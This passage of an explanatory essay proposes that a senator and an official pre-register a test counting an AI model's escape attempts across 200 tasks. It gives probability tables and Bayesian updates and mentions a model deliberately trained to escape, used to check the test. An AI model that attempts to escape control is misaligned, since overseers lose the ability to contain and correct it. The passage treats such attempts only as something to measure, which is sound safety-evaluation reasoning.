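They also write down what each of them will do after the test. If the model makes five or more attempts, the developer will fix it and repeat the test before release, and the official will publicly support the delay. If it makes four or fewer, the senator will stop asking for a delay. To check that the test can detect the problem, the laboratory first runs it on a model that engineers have deliberately trained to escape.

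The number five is a compromise. The chance of reaching it depends on how often the model really tries to escape:

| True rate of attempts per task | Chance of five or more in 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 37% |
| 5% | 97% |

To keep the calculation simple, suppose the true rate is either 5%, as the senator expects, or 0.5%, as the official expects. The senator is 80% confident in the higher rate, and the official is 10% confident in it. Five or more attempts would be about 270 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so that result should raise his confidence in the higher rate from 10% to about 97%. Four or fewer would lower hers from 80% to about 10%. Either result should persuade whoever was wrong, even though they began far apart.

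If the true rate is 2%, the test could easily come out either way. The two could reduce this problem by agreeing to run another 1,000 tasks if the first 200 produce between three and seven attempts. They would have to agree before the first test, because otherwise whoever disliked the result would be the one asking for more evidence.

This arrangement does not require the senator and the official to share values. The senator can still care more about accidents and the official more about China, and they may disagree again about the next model. Researchers routinely register their methods in advance, but opposing American officials do not appear to have made this kind of agreement about an AI model. It would be most useful while neither side can predict the result, because an official who is sure of losing has little reason to agree.
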